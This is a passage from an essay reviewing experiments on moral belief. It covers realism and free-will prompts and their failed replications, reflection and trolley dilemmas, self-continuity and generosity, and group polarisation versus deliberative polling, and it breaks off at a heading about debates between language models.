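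People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to give as those who heard the antirealist question or neither. The antirealist question had no detectable effect. Young and Durwin found a similar pattern online when they asked 191 people how much of an imaginary $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one, and $6.17 after a question about whether online studies are useful. The last two averages did not differ significantly.

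These results suggest that a reminder of moral realism may make people more generous, but not that antirealism makes them less so. It is also doubtful that the questions changed anyone's beliefs, since almost everyone agreed with whichever question they heard. Each question probably drew attention to something they already half believed. The realist question also mentioned people from elsewhere in the world, which may have made passers-by think of distant children as members of the same moral community. Durwin knew what the experiment was meant to show, though Young and Durwin report a similar pattern with canvassers who did not.

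In 2013, the psychologists Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak found something closer to erosion. In their first experiment, people who read an argument for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who read an argument for moral absolutism. In their second, people who read a relativist definition of morality said they would be more willing to commit petty theft. Like Young and Durwin's, these experiments would be more convincing if independent researchers had repeated them on a large scale.

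Repetition matters because a famous earlier experiment like this one did not replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely gave people a chance to cheat by overstating how many number puzzles they had solved. According to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, people in that experiment who had first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled ten books from high school. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread of individual scores around the average. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people, they could not reproduce the effect, as Medical Xpress reported in *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018). Young and Durwin had cited the original as evidence that moral reminders improve behaviour. Their own experiment used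 a different reminder, so its result could still be right, but it has lost some of its support.

### Telling people that free will is an illusion

Smilansky feared that people would behave worse if they stopped believing in free will, and the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler seemed to confirm this in 2008. In their first experiment, half of the 30 participants read Francis Crick's case against free will, and the other half read a passage of his about consciousness that did not mention free will. Everyone then did twenty arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters said that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless the person pressed the space bar, and asked everyone to solve the problems honestly. People who had read the case against free will let more answers appear.

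In the second experiment, with 122 people, some participants spent a minute thinking about each of fifteen statements against free will. They later took a test, scored it themselves, and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. They ended up with more money than people who had read other statements, and more than people who had no chance to cheat.

In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues calculated the size of these effects from the published data. The prompts had reduced belief in free will by 1.20 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.46 in the second, and increased cheating by 0.88 and 0.84. Effects this large from a few minutes of reading would be remarkable. But the first experiment had only about fifteen people in each group, so its data were compatible with a true effect on cheating anywhere from about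 0.1 to 1.6 standard deviations.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues then tried to reproduce the results in five online studies with American participants. To measure cheating, they gave people a fifteen-question test, showed them the answers and asked them to report their own scores. The ten highest scorers would each win $10. Nobody could check an individual's score, but if the prompt made people cheat, the group that received it should have reported a higher average.

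| Study | People | Prompt against free will | Belief in free will | Average score claimed out of 15 (prompted group, then control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | Fifteen statements, 30 seconds each | No significant change | Not measured |
| 2 | 283 | Crick's passage | No significant change | 9.5, 10.3 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick's passage, with the test straight afterwards | No significant change | 9.8, 10.1 |
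| 4 | 804 | Fifteen statements, 60 seconds each | Fell by 0.13 standard deviations | Not measured |
| 5 | 982 | Fifteen statements | Fell by 0.15 standard deviations | 9.9, 10.1 |

In all three studies that measured cheating, people who had read the case against free will claimed slightly lower scores than the others, though the differences were not significant. Belief in free will also fell very little in the two largest studies. Nadelhoffer and colleagues pooled the three studies that used the statements and estimated a fall of about a twelfth of a point on a five-point scale. When people rated on a slider how far they agreed that they had free will, the drop was larger, from 83 to 73 out of 100 in the fourth study. None of these studies included a group that could not cheat, so it is unclear how many people were tempted to.

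*Many Labs 5*, a registered replication of the first 2008 experiment, tested whether the original results could be defended on the grounds that Crick's passage is hard to follow or that the questionnaire about free will is unreliable. Some of its 621 participants did a close copy of the experiment, and others did a revised version with an easier passage and a better questionnaire. The revisions made no difference. With the data combined, people who had read the case against free will differed from those who had not by 0.064 standard deviations in belief and 0.076 in cheating, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for cheating ran from −0.082 to 0.22, which makes an effect like the original 0.88 very unlikely.

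Researchers have used similar prompts to study gratitude, prejudice, punishment and conformity, among other things. A 2022 meta-analysis pooled the results of 145 of these experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The figures below show the average effect of prompts against free will, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
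| Belief in determinism | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 |
| Cheating | +0.39 | −0.12 to +0.91 |
| Conformity | +0.26 | −0.16 to +0.68 |
| Punishment | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.07 |

The prompts seem to change what people say they believe, though not by much. The effect on antisocial behaviour looks larger, but it came mostly from small studies. With fifteen people in each group, a difference normally has to be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant, whereas with 500 in each group 0.12 is enough. So if researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published small studies will report large effects even if the true effect is zero. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published studies and 0.15 in unpublished ones, and two standard corrections for publication bias both reduced the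 overall effect to zero.

The experiments supported Pereboom's hopes for a less punitive society no more than Smilansky's fears. On average, people punished slightly less after the prompts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Professional judges who read texts arguing against free will also reported believing in it less, but their judgments did not change.

### What a short prompt can show

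The replications are good evidence that reading a few pages by Crick does not make people cheat. They are much weaker evidence about people who are convinced by Galen Strawson's argument and believe its conclusion for years.

One reason is that the prompts change belief so little. Suppose that lowering belief in free will by a full standard deviation made people cheat 0.2 standard deviations more. A prompt that lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by only 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group, far more than any of these experiments had. A modest effect of belief on behaviour could therefore exist without being detected.

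The effect of a prompt also depends on how hard people think about it, and it fades. In the pooled experiments, belief in free will fell by 0.46 standard deviations among people who had to summarise or rewrite the message straight away, but by only 0.22 among those who just read or watched it. It fell by 0.38 when researchers measured it immediately and by 0.21 when people did another task first. Idealised reflection would take far more effort than writing a summary, so it could change beliefs much more. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether behaviour would change too. A woman may come to doubt free will and still refuse to cheat because she thinks cheating is unfair, a view that need not depend on her beliefs about free will.

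Crone and Levy (2018) avoided these problems in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* by studying the beliefs people already had. In four studies with 921 Americans, they measured generosity by letting people divide money between themselves and a charity. In three of the studies, they also measured cheating by having people roll a die in private and report the number, which determined a bonus. If people who doubted free will were less honest, they would have reported numbers that earned larger bonuses on average.

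Belief in free will had a correlation of −0.06 with generosity and −0.03 with cheating, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Neither figure was significantly different from zero. The measures could detect differences between people, because those who said that being moral was central to who they were gave more (0.17) and cheated less (−0.16).

Other evidence is less clear. In 2009 Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall linked disbelief in free will to aggression and unhelpfulness. *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a 2023 study that again found that people who believed in free will were more willing to help others. But according to the study's title, belief in dualism, the idea that a person is more than a physical body, predicts helping better than belief in free will does. Crone and Levy also found that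 dualists cheated slightly less than others (−0.13), though they were no more generous. In the pooled experiments, prompts against free will weakened belief in dualism at least as much as belief in free will, so if such a prompt did change someone's behaviour, it would be hard to tell which belief was responsible.

None of these correlations shows that changing a belief would change behaviour. Dualists may, for example, be more religious and have learned at church to help others. Most of the people in these studies also had not reached their views on free will by long reflection.

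### Doubting the self

Many dualists believe in the kind of deep self that Parfit rejected. When he gave up this belief, he became less concerned about his own future and more concerned about other people. Psychologists have studied how people's sense of connection to their future selves affects saving and giving.

Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky reported in 2011 that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more likely to choose a small reward soon over a larger one later, and wanted more compensation for waiting to receive a gift card. The same was true of people whom the researchers had led to expect that their identity would change. In 2015 Bartels and Urminsky reported that feeling connected to the future self reduced people's spending only if they were also thinking about what else the money could buy. Someone might therefore care a great deal about her old age and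 still overspend because she doesn't think about other uses for the money while shopping.

Findings on giving seem to fit what Parfit described. In four studies that Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and the philosopher Shaun Nichols reported in 2013, people who expected their beliefs, values and goals to change more over time were more generous. Three studies involved real donations to charity, and the fourth involved imaginary choices about sharing with loved ones.

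Together, these results suggest that people who feel distant from their future selves care less about saving money for them. They may spend the money on themselves now or give it away, and the experiments do not show which they would do if they could do either. The experiments also concern how much people expect to change, not whether they believe in a deep self. A woman who expects to have quite different values at seventy may still believe that the same soul will have them. After the failures of the free will experiments, it would be sensible to repeat these on a larger scale before relying on them.

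Tibetan Buddhist monks have thought about the self for much longer than anyone in these experiments. Their tradition teaches that there is no lasting self, and that understanding this reduces selfishness and the fear of death. In 2018 Nichols, Nina Strohminger, Arun Rai and Jay Garfield compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues over time, so the researchers expected them to be less afraid of death and more generous.

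Contrary to expectation, the monastics were significantly more afraid of death than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

This does not show that the doctrine makes people fearful or selfish. People who fear death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and monks who meditate on death may be more aware of their fear, or more honest about it. The question about giving up life was also hypothetical, and giving up life is a different kind of generosity from donating to charity. But the monastics are a serious difficulty for anyone who expects people's feelings to change when their view of the self does. Parfit remained concerned for his own future despite his arguments, and the monks' fear of death may be just as persistent, even after years of studying a doctrine that gives them a reason to lose it.

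## Experiments on whether more thinking makes moral judgement more impartial

The free will and relativism prompts gave people a new claim to consider. Other experimenters have instead changed how long or how hard people think. Most of them wanted to test the dual-process theory behind Greene's argument against deontology. According to this theory, deontological judgements are fast and emotional, while slower, effortful reasoning usually leads to utilitarian ones. The theory implies that if people thought for longer, many would move towards utilitarianism and so towards one another.

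### Two trolleys and a brain scanner

Greene uses the theory to explain why most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In his view, imagining pushing someone to his death triggers a strong emotional reaction that reasoning rarely overrides, while imagining pulling a lever triggers little or none.

In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas that researchers then associated with emotion were more active when a dilemma involved personal violence, and areas important for working memory were more active when it did not. People were unusually slow to call personal violence appropriate, as if they had to overcome something first. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) reported that areas linked to abstract reasoning and self-control were active when people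 worked through difficult cases of this kind.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the 2001 scans compared two kinds of story, so they did not show that people who approved of the sacrifice used different parts of the brain from people who rejected it. Quinlan and Cohen also doubt that an answer reveals the reasoning behind it. If half the participants choose to divert the trolley, researchers conclude that half reasoned like utilitarians, but random answers would produce the same result.

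Guy Kahane and colleagues suspected that the extra effort came from giving a counterintuitive answer, whatever its content. To test this, they needed dilemmas in which the deontological answer was the counterintuitive one. They asked 18 people for their unreflective judgements and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 gave it. By this measure, refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm was counterintuitive. They then scanned a separate group. *On the Wrong Track* (2012) reports that approving of the push and refusing to lie were associated with strikingly similar brain activity, and that almost all the apparent differences between utilitarian and deontological judgements came from how intuitive the answers were.

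Greene now puts more weight on studies of patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which weakens emotional responses, are much more likely than others to approve of sacrificing one person for several. Several studies of patients with hippocampal damage found the opposite. This is good evidence that emotion helps to explain why people refuse to sacrifice one person for several, but poor evidence about reflection, because losing an emotional reaction doesn't make a patient think about the question for longer.

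### Less time and less attention

If reasoning has to override an emotional reaction, anything that hampers reasoning should make people more deontological. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, had 82 people judge dilemmas while searching for digits on a screen. The digit search did not make them approve of the sacrifice less often, but it slowed only their utilitarian answers, by about three-quarters of a second. Greene and colleagues took this as support for the theory.

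Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found a change in the answers themselves. They gave some psychology students eight seconds to answer each question and made others wait three minutes. The hurried students rejected the sacrifice more often, but only in dilemmas where someone uses force on a victim as a means of saving others. The result was similar in a second experiment, where they only told students to answer quickly or to take their time. A further group spent three minutes on a distracting task, then answered intuitively. This group approved of the sacrifice exactly as often as students who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control a first reaction, though the reaction may just have faded.

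Later researchers with larger samples did not find the same result. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, compared Japanese students' quick and deliberate answers to the standard trolley case.

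| Experiment | People | Approved of the sacrifice when hurried | Approved with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, time limit, victim used as a means | 67 | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, instructions only, victim used as a means | 80 | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, all four dilemmas | 1,102 | 49% | 45% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, footbridge only | 1,102 | 25% | 15% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues, standard trolley case | 119 | 53% | 44% |

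The difference across all four of Tinghög and colleagues' dilemmas could easily be due to chance. The difference on the footbridge dilemma is unlikely to be, and it runs against Greene's theory. The time limit seems to have made people less reflective. In a separate session with tighter limits, 34% of hurried people fell for a simple trick question about jellybeans, compared with 18% of those who had to wait. Tinghög and colleagues also had 311 Swedish students answer the same dilemmas, some of them after a tiring task or while memorising digits, and again found no overall effect. Having longer to think also made little difference to how much people gave to charity. In the larger experiment, they gave away a small sum instead of keeping it 46% of the time with a delay and 44% without one.

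*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies (14,003 participants) that used time limits, distracting tasks, tiring tasks or prompts to think carefully. On average, more reflection made people more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), which would raise approval of a sacrifice from 50% to about 53%. This may be an overestimate, because small studies that contradicted Greene's theory seem to have gone unpublished. One correction for this bias reduced the effect to −0.02 and another to −0.11. The estimate was no larger for the difficult personal dilemmas that Greene regards as the best test.

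Rehren's result does not rule out an effect in some conditions. Studies that confirmed that their method had changed how people were thinking showed a slightly larger average effect of 0.11, just distinguishable from zero. Time may also matter more for some other moral choices. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) found that 1,500 people cared more about equal shares and less about the total when they had to divide money quickly. This fits Greene's theory, since utilitarians care about the total. But extra time did not make people keep less for themselves.

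### Prompts to reflect

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to encourage reasoning rather than hamper it. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants who took the test before reading three dilemmas rated the sacrifice as more acceptable (3.77 on a seven-point scale) than those who took it afterwards (3.25).

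Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes other attempts to repeat the experiment. Attie and Knobe, with about 300 people, found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, which did not differ significantly. Fereday found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but with only 17 people. Many online survey takers have seen the bat-and-ball problem before, and it won't prompt reflection in those who remember the answer.

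In a second experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene, participants read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex, use contraception and suffer no harm. Some then read a weak defence of the couple, and others a strong one. The strong defence was in effect a debunking argument: disgust at incest evolved to prevent children with genetic defects, so it is no guide to a case in which no child can result. It persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had extra time to think before answering. Time therefore seems to have helped people tell a good argument from a bad one, which is different from pushing everyone towards one moral theory.

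Reflection can also make people pay more attention to moral rules, as most deontologists would expect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* varied both the consequences of an act and whether a moral rule forbids it, to measure separately how much each matters to people. According to the summary in Kara-Yakoubian (2025), *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to rules, but their sensitivity to consequences did not change.

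### Answering first and reconsidering later

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested whether people reach utilitarian judgements by correcting a first reaction. In four studies, participants answered each dilemma in a hurry while memorising a pattern of dots, then answered again with no time limit. If utilitarian judgements come from correction, many people should start with a deontological answer and switch. But in more than 70% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too. Researchers who used the same method with games about sharing money found that most selfish choices and most generous choices had also been made in the first answer.

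Kahane's *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), which argues against using such dilemmas to study utilitarianism, helps to explain this result. Nobody needs to think hard to see that five lives are more than one, so people who struggle are more likely weighing several moral considerations against one another. People who refuse the sacrifice seem to feel this conflict too. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017) offers evidence that they are sensitive to the greater number of lives even when a memory task limits their thinking.

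Greene has accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster, but he still thinks the two come from different systems in the brain, one more emotional and one more rational. This keeps much of the theory but gives up the part most relevant to longer reflection. If both answers come to mind immediately, extra time lets people choose between them, and the revised theory doesn't predict which they will choose.

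Even if more thinking reliably made people more utilitarian, that would not show that utilitarianism is correct. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises psychologists for assuming that slow, deliberate thinking is right by definition. Street's argument that we reflect with contaminated tools supports the same caution, since people deliberate with values that may be mistaken.

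### Are reflective people more utilitarian?

How reflective people habitually are predicts their moral judgements better than the brief experiments do. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2021) reports eight studies in which people who reasoned better, or who had a more reflective style of thinking, preferred utilitarian solutions. They did not seem to care any less about harm.

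Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point out that most such studies ask only whether a sacrifice is permissible, whereas utilitarians think it is the best thing to do, and usually that it is required. When Royzman and colleagues (2015) asked separately whether the sacrifice was permissible or required, people who scored higher on the reflection test were more likely to call it permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies). They were no more likely to call it required (−0.03 and −0.13).

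Gouiran and Cova propose that reflective people approve more of sacrifices partly because they are more lenient in general. They wrote short stories about minor wrongs that left little room for debate and tested them on samples of 455 and 428 people. The more reflective participants condemned these wrongs less harshly, and this leniency helped explain the link between reflection and approval of sacrifices. Jaquet and Cova had earlier asked about people who could give most of their fortune to charity but decline. Reflective participants were less likely to condemn them, although a strict utilitarian would condemn them more.

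If reflection causes this leniency, it might lead to mild erosion, in which people keep their values but blame one another less. The studies cannot show that reflection is the cause, because clever or well-educated people may have picked up more tolerant attitudes from those around them.

### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

Utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two main ways. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, published in 2025, describes them as a willingness to harm some people for the greater good and a refusal to favour anyone because they are close to us. That refusal is the impartial benevolence that de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend. Trolley dilemmas measure only the willingness to harm.

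Kahane and colleagues (2015) ran four studies to test whether approval of sacrificing one person to save many goes with impartial concern for others. People who approved of such sacrifices were more likely to accept egoism, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity. They also scored higher on psychopathic traits and were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business. Their approval did not predict whether they thought people should help distant strangers or make sacrifices themselves, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reasons.

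Tinghög and colleagues found a similar pattern between the sexes. Men approved of the sacrifice more often than women (53% to 44%) but gave the money to charity less often (41% to 56%). So even if reflection made people more willing to push, it would not necessarily make them more impartial. Researchers increasingly recognise this. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, from July 2026, states that its yes-or-no questions measure only the willingness to harm and limits its conclusions accordingly.

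### Asking people to be impartial

Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tried to produce impartiality directly, using the "veil of ignorance", an idea that John Rawls made famous. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Huang and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case, and to say what they would want the decision-maker to do. Anyone who wants to survive should favour the push, which raises their chance of living from one in six to five in six.

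Participants then judged the ordinary version of the case and were more likely to approve of the push than people who had not done the exercise. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, the exercise also led to more utilitarian choices about medical care and driverless cars. In one experiment with real money, it made people more likely to give to the more effective of two charities. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, such as that people had only been practising probability.

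The donations suggest that the exercise affects concern for others as well as willingness to harm. But the instructions told people to ignore which person they were, so they did not discover impartiality by thinking harder. The father who puts his daughter first could agree with the exercise's answer and still say that he is not behind a veil and knows which child is his. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would reject utilitarianism because they would not gamble with their basic interests.

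### A class that changed what students bought

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) studied whether moral argument changes behaviour outside the laboratory. They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charitable giving.

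The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterward, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52% among the rest, so the class seems to have prevented about one meat purchase in seven. In a second study, published in 2021, the share fell from 51% to 42% among students who took such a class and did not change in a comparison group.

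These results are impressive compared with the failed attempts to change behaviour by having people read a page of Francis Crick. The students spent much longer on the question, and the argument was about something they did every day. Many of the students who came to think factory-farmed meat unethical presumably still ate some. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference. They also did not give any students an equally good argument for eating meat, so it is unclear whether the students were persuaded by this particular argument or influenced by a teacher who chose the reading.

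Extra thinking time, then, does little in laboratory experiments to move people towards a common view. Particular arguments and exercises do move them, but the researchers chose the direction. People reflecting on their own would have to find the arguments themselves, and would come across arguments on both sides. The experiments don't show which of these would persuade people after years of thought.

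## Experiments on moral discussion in groups

People usually hear moral arguments from friends, colleagues and fellow members of a church or party, many of whom already agree with them. Discussion can therefore bring opinions together or drive them apart, depending largely on who takes part. Psychologists came across this effect while studying attitudes to risk.

### How like-minded groups become more extreme

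Around 1960, J. A. F. Stoner gave graduate students of management problems about risk. In one, somebody with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to name the lowest chance of the company doing well that would justify the move. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reports that twelve of the thirteen groups chose riskier answers than their typical member had given at first. When the students answered alone again, 39% of their opinions had become riskier, 16% had become more cautious, and the rest had not changed.

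Later researchers found that groups could become more cautious too, for example about whether someone should marry. Both results fit a pattern called group polarisation, in which discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. A group of moderates can polarise without becoming extremists, because the term describes a shift relative to where the group began.

Sunstein describes two mechanisms, each with much experimental support. One is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose that five people lean towards stricter gun laws. They all know the same one argument against such laws, and each knows two arguments in favour that the others have not heard. After they talk, each knows ten arguments in favour and one against, and has good reason to feel more confident. Nobody has reasoned badly, but they may have missed nine good arguments on the other side.

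The other mechanism is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, and they want to think well of themselves. A woman who sees herself as a keen feminist may discover that her friends are just as keen, and take a stronger position to keep that view of herself. Conformity alone would not explain the groups' shift, because it would pull everyone towards the group's average, and these groups move past it.

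More knowledge would weaken the first mechanism, since someone who had heard every argument could not be misled by a lopsided selection. It is less clear that more knowledge would stop people from caring what their friends think. Solomon Asch showed how strong that concern can be even when nobody offers arguments. He asked people to match the lengths of lines after several others, secretly working for him, had given an obviously wrong answer. People who normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. They made far fewer mistakes if one other person answered correctly or if they could answer in private.

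### Prejudice, politics and punishment

David Myers and George Bishop tested moral attitudes by having high school students discuss racial issues. According to Macmillan's *Group polarization*, a textbook summary of their data, discussion increased prejudice in a highly prejudiced group and reduced it in a group that was not. Sunstein reports the same pattern among white people asked whether white racism was to blame for the conditions African Americans faced in cities.

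Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Each group came from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. On all three issues, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, so the two sides ended up further apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, add that opinions within each side became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously. The sample was small, and since no group mixed the two cities, the experiment does not show how the same people would have reacted to their opponents' arguments.

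Some arguments may also be more persuasive than others in any group. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens in total. When jurors rated how severely to punish a defendant, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarisation predicts. But when juries set damages in dollars, they systematically awarded more than their median member had proposed beforehand. The researchers think arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. If so, people could converge on a harsh verdict because it is easier to argue for, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the verdict is fair.

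### Mixed groups with briefing papers

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling, a method that removes much of what makes groups polarise. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together for a few days in small mixed groups. Everyone receives briefing papers that experts with opposing views have checked. Trained moderators make sure the groups cover both sides, without hinting at their own opinions, and the participants question panels of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody has to vote or reach a group decision, and at the end everyone fills in the original survey again confidentially.

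*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about thirteen. On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans began on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party taking the strongest possible position. The table gives the parties' average support for four of these before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

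| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

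The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19, the change was statistically significant or put both parties on the same side. A control group of 844 people who stayed at home hardly changed. People who began at 0 or 10 could only move inwards, so some of their movement might have happened anyway, but on all 26 proposals the gap between them narrowed significantly more than in the control group. Each party's supporters also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' ratings rose by 13 points and Republicans' by 14, both from about 20.

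In all four rows of the table, the parties moved in the same direction instead of meeting in the middle. Republicans became much less keen to turn refugees away, Democrats, who were already less keen, became slightly more so in their opposition, and both parties became less supportive of bonds for newborns. People on both sides may have recognised the better arguments, or the briefing papers or the mood of the room may have influenced everyone alike. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, so deliberate steering by moderators is unlikely. This does not show that the briefing papers were balanced, and there is no agreed way to measure balance on a moral question.

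Sunstein and Fishkin disagree less than their titles suggest. Sunstein noticed in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarise, and credited the materials that presented each side's claims. Fishkin and colleagues think the lack of a vote matters too, because people feel less pressure to go along with the group. Secrecy alone does not seem to be enough, since even the anonymous opinions in Colorado became more extreme. Good information alone may not be enough either, because in earlier deliberative polls, people who received information without discussing it changed their minds little or not at all.

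### Going home again

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single liberal-to-conservative score. The scores had moved a long way back towards where they began, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from that in the control group.

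Other effects lasted. The participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing. A year after the weekend, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. This is strange if their views on policy had mostly returned to normal. The researchers suggest that the weekend made participants more interested in politics, especially those with moderate views, who then voted more in line with their opinions. They found no sign that the difference came from different kinds of people dropping out of the two groups.

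Fishkin and colleagues do not think the return to old opinions counts against deliberative polling, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of consulting the public, but it does not show what people would think after much longer reflection. The opinions people held in Dallas may have been their considered views, which they lost on returning to ordinary life, or the group there may have influenced them as much as the people around them at home did later.

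### Talking and confidence

Discussion can change how confident people are as well as what they think. Some philosophers hold the conciliatory view that a person should become less confident when she finds that an equally capable person disagrees. Crisp's advice to suspend judgement in ethics is a strong version of this view. Other philosophers hold the steadfast view that she may remain just as confident.

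Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, studied German teenagers who attended a weekend workshop on either project management or the ethics of genetic technology. Before and after the workshop, they said how far they agreed with 35 moral claims, such as that genetic testing is wrong even if a hereditary disease runs in the family, and how confident they were in each answer. The teenagers disagreed widely at the start.

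| | Ethics workshop | Project management workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in moral answers | 71.1% → 80.1% | 68.4% → 69.9% |
| Confidence in factual answers | 51.3% → 73.7% | 50.4% → 49.8% |

The teenagers who had discussed ethics became more confident, which fits neither philosophical view. They also chose the strongest possible answers more often, in 26% of cases instead of 19%. Some of their new confidence was clearly misplaced, since their confidence in wrong answers to factual questions rose from 42.6% to 68.5%. However, they also reduced their factual errors more than the control group did.

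The evidence is weak in several ways. The study had only 33 teenagers, who chose their own workshops. The researchers also treated each answer as a separate piece of data, so 16 people supplied 560 pairs of ratings. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, this makes the results look more certain than they are. The ethics workshop also included reading and expert talks, and a teenager who has just learned a lot about genetics may reasonably feel surer. A stricter test would give everyone the same information and vary only whether they met people who disagreed.

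### Debates between language models

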